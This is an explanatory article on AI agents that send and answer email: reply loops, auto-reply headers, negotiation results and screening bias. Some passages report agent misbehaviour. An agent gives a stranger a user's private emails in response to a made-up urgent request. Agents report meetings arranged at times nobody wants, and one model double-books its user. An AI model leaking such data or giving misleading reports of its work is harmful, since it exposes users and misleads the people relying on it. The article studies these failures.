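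If only the client's agent sends emails without a person checking them first, the consultant is the only person reading the exchange. The agent can answer each of the consultant's emails within seconds and at almost no cost, so a long exchange now tires the consultant more than the client.

### When automatic replies answer each other

Automatic email replies could trigger each other in a loop long before language models existed. Suppose a consultant and a client both go on holiday and turn on out-of-office replies that answer every message. The client's last email triggers the consultant's notice, which triggers the client's, and the exchange continues until someone comes back or a mailbox fills up.

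*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), known as RFC 3834, set out the standard remedy. It adds a line called Auto-Submitted to the message's headers, which mail apps normally hide. The value "auto-replied" marks an automatic answer, and "auto-generated" marks other automatic mail, such as a nightly report. Software should not automatically answer a message whose Auto-Submitted value is anything other than "no". The consultant's notice would therefore reach the client with this line in its headers, and her mailbox would not send an automatic reply.

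Moore's other rules limit the damage when one side ignores the mark:

- An absence notice should go to the same sender only once in several days, with seven as the default.
- An automatic reply should go to a single address.
- The reply can carry an empty return address, which gives other automatic software nowhere to answer.

The standard also fits today's agents well. Moore's definition of a "personal responder" includes software that analyses mail sent to one address and chooses its answer accordingly. An inbox agent with standing permission to reply does this, so its emails should carry the mark.

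A draft that the consultant sends should not carry the mark, because Moore reserves it for mail that no human submitted manually. This applies even if the agent wrote the whole draft and the consultant didn't read it. An approval prompt falls between manual and automatic submission, since the consultant clicks to approve but the software submits the message.

### Why an agent's email may carry no mark

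An agent that works through its owner's ordinary account uses the same mail service as the owner. The app composes the headers, so it can include or omit Auto-Submitted, the header that marks automatic mail. The recipient's server can't use SPF, DKIM or DMARC to tell whether the agent or the owner sent a message, because those checks identify the sending domain, which is genuine in both cases. The standard only recommends Auto-Submitted, so servers have no grounds for rejecting mail without it.

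Vendors also have a practical reason to leave out the marking. If both agents followed the standard, the client's agent would not answer a marked reply. This would prevent endless exchanges, but it would also prevent almost all others, including the three or four messages that two agents might need to arrange a meeting.

An earlier draft from the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, got around this with an "inter-application" value for programs that answered each other's automatic messages. The value was followed by a number that increased as the programs replied, and the receiving program was responsible for stopping the loop. The published standard dropped that value, but it lets consenting parties use private ones that begin with "x-". Two vendors could therefore agree on a private value with a counter and have their agents stop after, say, six messages. An out-of-office program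 that follows Moore's rules would still ignore mail marked with that value.

### A meeting that two agents arrange

Suppose the consultant's agent and the client's agent may both send without asking. A good exchange about Thursday's meeting could be short:

1. The client's agent reads her calendar and asks to move the one-hour meeting. It offers Tuesday between two and five, or Wednesday morning.
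2. The consultant's agent finds that Tuesday at three is free, reserves that hour in the calendar and accepts it by email.
3. The client's agent checks that the hour is still free and sends a calendar invitation. The consultant's agent accepts the invitation and writes nothing more.

The opening message gives the other agent a real choice, so one reply is enough. Reserving the hour keeps another client from taking it in the meantime, and the invitation clearly ends the exchange.

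Now suppose the client's agent offers only Tuesday at two. The consultant is busy then, so the consultant's agent declines and suggests Wednesday at four. The client's agent declines that too, but the start of the exchange is no longer in its context, so it offers Tuesday at two again. The agents can continue like this for hours. A filter that looks for identical replies may not catch the loop, because a language model words each refusal a little differently.

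The agents might instead widen their search and settle on Friday at 7.30 a.m. Both calendars are empty then only because neither user works that early or thought to block the time. Each agent reports that it has arranged the meeting, but neither user wants to attend. If either user had checked a draft, they would probably have seen the problem from the time alone and stopped it.

#### How agents come to repeat themselves

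Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, tested how forgetting affects this kind of negotiation. Their simulated agent organised up to 20 meetings at once, each with five invitees. After two rounds of replies, it had to propose new times for one meeting that was still open. With 20 meetings under way, the results depended heavily on what the agent had kept:

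| What the agent kept | Proposals that repeated a rejected time |
|---|---|
| The newest messages | 97% |
| The most recently active conversations, in full | 80% |
| Conversations that the model chose | 58% |
| Everything | About 11% |

Keeping everything took 10.5 times as many tokens as fetching only the relevant conversation. With two meetings, the methods for limiting memory performed about equally well.

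The memory limits were no more than 1,500 tokens, or roughly two pages of text. Current agents can hold far more. An inbox agent can also reread the earlier refusals in the email thread before every reply, so it doesn't need to remember them.

There is less evidence that agents fall into loops by themselves. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. The agents had their own email accounts, chat access and computers. After a researcher instructed two of them to answer every message with a follow-up question, they kept up a conversation on the chat service Discord, not by email, for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In an earlier incident, a person had been prompting the pair every few messages, but the exchange looked like an accidental loop, so the owner shut down an agent.

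One agent in the same trial announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to mute the conversation and replied whenever somebody new addressed it. A limit on email replies therefore needs to be in the software around the model, for the same reason as a limit on sending.

### Reaching an agreement and getting a good one

Two agents that avoid loops may still serve their users badly. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, an agent negotiates a meeting time or a purchase for a user with an agent representing the other side. The researchers designed the scheduling tasks so that the user's most preferred times were the other side's least preferred. The agents had up to ten rounds to agree.

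The four models Microsoft tested booked nearly every meeting and closed nearly every sale. But the meeting times tended to suit the other side, and the buyers' agents paid at or near the highest price their users would accept. In one scheduling task, GPT-4.1 accepted the first time slot offered without checking the calendar, and double-booked its user. Telling agents to consult every source and push for the best result helped, but didn't fully solve the problem. These were older models, and today's may bargain better.

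A person who sees only "purchase agreed" has little reason to suspect a poor deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them on Slack for a week without anyone approving the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people exchanged the goods in person afterward.

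Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker Claude model. The median price was $12. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. People rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in another, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

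The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic gave each of them $100 to spend, so they may have been easy to please. One of them ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which he would have caught by glancing at a draft. Participants couldn't have seen from a draft that a better agent could have saved them a few dollars, because the text of an offer doesn't show what the other side would have accepted.

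### Four settings with something to share

Sometimes separate agents produce a poor result for the whole group. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of serving several people who shared something scarce. Either one agent acted for everybody, or each person had an agent and the agents could exchange messages. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and normally ran each of them 20 times. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, as a share of the best possible outcome:

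| What people shared | One agent for everybody | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| A limited overnight budget for AI research jobs | 64% | 30% |
| Limited time to test software fixes before a release | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full appointment calendar | 84% | 71% |

In the research setting, many agents in larger groups did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. In the clinic setting, Opus 5 often booked an urgent patient on a later day because it would not move a routine appointment.

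The fourth setting is closest to ordinary correspondence. In it, four to 16 people shared a food order or a booking, and one made a specific request, such as offering to pay more so that others could pay less. A single agent met the request about twice as often as separate agents.

One likely reason is that agents acted before reading their messages. The agent that finalised the order or booking had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed cases, but had it in context in only 47% to 67%. The group met the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in that agent's context, compared with 19% to 36% when it wasn't.

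Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its waiting messages. Opus 5 met the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% without the rule. An inbox agent could similarly check for new mail in the thread just before sending, so that it doesn't confirm Tuesday a minute after the client has withdrawn the offer.

Better instructions can also help. In the clinic, rules such as booking the patient before ending the call raised the separate Opus 5 agents to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. The consultant and the client could rarely use a single agent anyway, because each would have to let it read a private calendar and trust it to treat both fairly.

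### Agents that choose what people see

An agent on the receiving end may also decide which emails to show its user. The technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, describes letting agents pick out the emails that need an answer but rejecting every reply they draft. Siegler wants to know what goes out under Siegler's own name, and finds reviewing drafts tedious. At first Siegler also checked the inbox directly, but stopped after a few months of good results.

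This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but checking drafts doesn't catch mistakes in screening. If the agent doesn't flag the client's email, the consultant has no draft to check, and the client can't tell whether the consultant is busy, has refused or never saw the message.

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, August 2026) suggests that the choice of model could affect whose requests succeed. The researchers had five models play a professor whom strangers asked for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. The models approved every request when they saw one at a time, so the researchers made them choose between two requesters, one from the Global North and one from the Global South (a group of mostly poorer countries).

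Three large models chose the requester from the Global South in 75% to 87% of cases and strongly favoured people from low-income countries. Two small models chose the Global South requester in only 15% and 30% of cases. The order of the options also affected the choice. The small model Llama typically chose the Global South requester about 5% of the time when that person was listed second, and 52% when that person was listed first.

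This test forced a choice between two people, whereas a professor with a working inbox could send the article to both. The approvals in the first test suggest that a model would often do the same. The results are more relevant to an agent that shows its user only the ten most important emails, because it has to leave some out and the user may never see how it chose.

Sreedhar and colleagues tested ranking messages by an optional deposit, which senders got back if the recipient read and answered the message. In simulations with heavy spam, agents that read messages with deposits first found about 60% of the people a request needed, while agents that read messages in order of arrival missed every relevant request. A deposit would make bulk outreach more expensive, but known correspondents would need an exemption, since a client shouldn't have to pay to reach her own consultant.

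### Whether anybody needs the prose

A common complaint about AI email is that one agent expands a short point into an email and another shrinks it back. For example, a client types "move Thurs?", her agent writes 120 polite words that nobody reads, and her consultant's agent reduces them to "wants to reschedule". Each conversion can also change the meaning, so that "Tuesday might work" becomes "Tuesday would work well" in the email and "Tuesday confirmed" in the summary.

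Some evidence suggests that agents can coordinate better without free-form prose. In Zou, Yao and colleagues' *CalBench* (2026), five agents with private calendars had to schedule a series of three-participant meetings. Seven language models scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings, using about three to four messages per scheduled meeting. A simple program scheduled all of them, using two messages per meeting. Each participant sent the organiser a number for how inconvenient each time slot was, and the organiser chose the slot with the lowest total.

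The program's advantage came from both the information it shared and the way it shared it. Another fixed protocol, which revealed only whether a proposed slot was possible, scheduled about 62% of meetings and needed more than seven messages for each. But a client may not want to give an outside organiser a score for every hour of her week.

A separate channel for agents could carry such data. *LLM-X* (2026) proposes an exchange where personal agents negotiate. In its tests, one agent collected offers from up to 12 contractors in runs of up to 12 hours. The contractors were Python programs designed for reproducible results, so the tests are better evidence of how the exchange works than of how well language models would bargain on it. Both sides would also have to join the exchange, whereas the client and the consultant already have email.

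Readable email has other advantages. If the consultant and the client later disagree about the price, both can read the same words without relying on either agent's summary. Either of them can also step into the exchange halfway through and reply personally. The client's agent often can't determine whether a person or software will read its message. Moore's standard deals with this by having personal responders assume a human reader and send brief, plain text.

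The complaint therefore applies better to padding than to prose. "Can we move Thursday to Tuesday at three?" is quick for a person to read and easy for an agent to use. A calendar invitation can add the date in a form software reads directly, while the email keeps the sentence for people.

### Inboxes that belong to agents

Several companies now give agents their own email addresses. AgentMail, a startup backed by Y Combinator, argues that Gmail suits agents poorly because it charges for each inbox, restricts sending and doesn't let software create new inboxes. Cloudflare's *Email agent* explains how developers can let agents send and receive email on their own domain.

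People use AI agents' email addresses much as they would a colleague's. In Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026), the company Mixus describes lawyers emailing tasks to its agent in ordinary language, so they don't have to learn a new program. Investors can copy the research firm Sacra's agent into a team discussion, and it replies with data and analysis.

An agent with its own email address doesn't need access to a user's mailbox. Without that access, it can't delete the user's emails or pass its reply off as the user's. But it also can't look up details such as an agreed price unless somebody forwards the thread, so it lacks much of what makes an inbox agent useful.

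AgentMail promises no restrictive sending limits, which is convenient but becomes a problem if two agents keep replying to each other. If each took ten seconds to reply, together they would send 8,640 emails a day. Nylas' *Give your agent its own email* describes sending quotas that would stop such a loop early. Nylas also lets developers block incoming mail by address or domain, which helps because anyone who knows an agent's address can send it instructions.

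MachineMail, which launched in November 2026, rates each message for hostile intent before the agent reads it, according to Neely (2026) in *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)*. The trial by Shapira and colleagues shows why companies worry about hostile messages. A researcher invented an urgent project and asked someone else's agent over Discord for its recent emails. The agent handed over messages that included a Social Security number and bank details. The request contained no obviously hostile wording, so a filter might have let it through.

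Neely also asks on whose authority an agent responds. If the consultant's firm has a scheduling agent that confirms £4,800, the client may reasonably think the firm has agreed. The firm could limit the agent to proposing times and have it pass questions about money to a named person.

#### Marking and authenticating agent mail

Some agents already identify themselves in the text of their emails. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, JayJay describes receiving two sales emails after posting a comment about a database program. Both agents volunteered that they were AI. A person can easily understand such a statement, but mail software would have to interpret the wording of each one.

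The internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton has proposed a universal mark for machine-generated mail, with types such as errors and warnings. He would also require every automatic reply to identify the message it answers. The recipient's mail service could then check whether one of its users had sent that message, and treat the reply as a probable forgery if none had.

A firm could combine these ideas by giving its agents a separate domain, signing their mail with DKIM and adding the Auto-Submitted header. A client's mail app could then verify the domain and label the message as automatic. The client's agent could continue a routine exchange about scheduling but show her any message that mentions a price. The signature would prove that the email came from the firm's domain, but not that anyone at the firm had approved the price.
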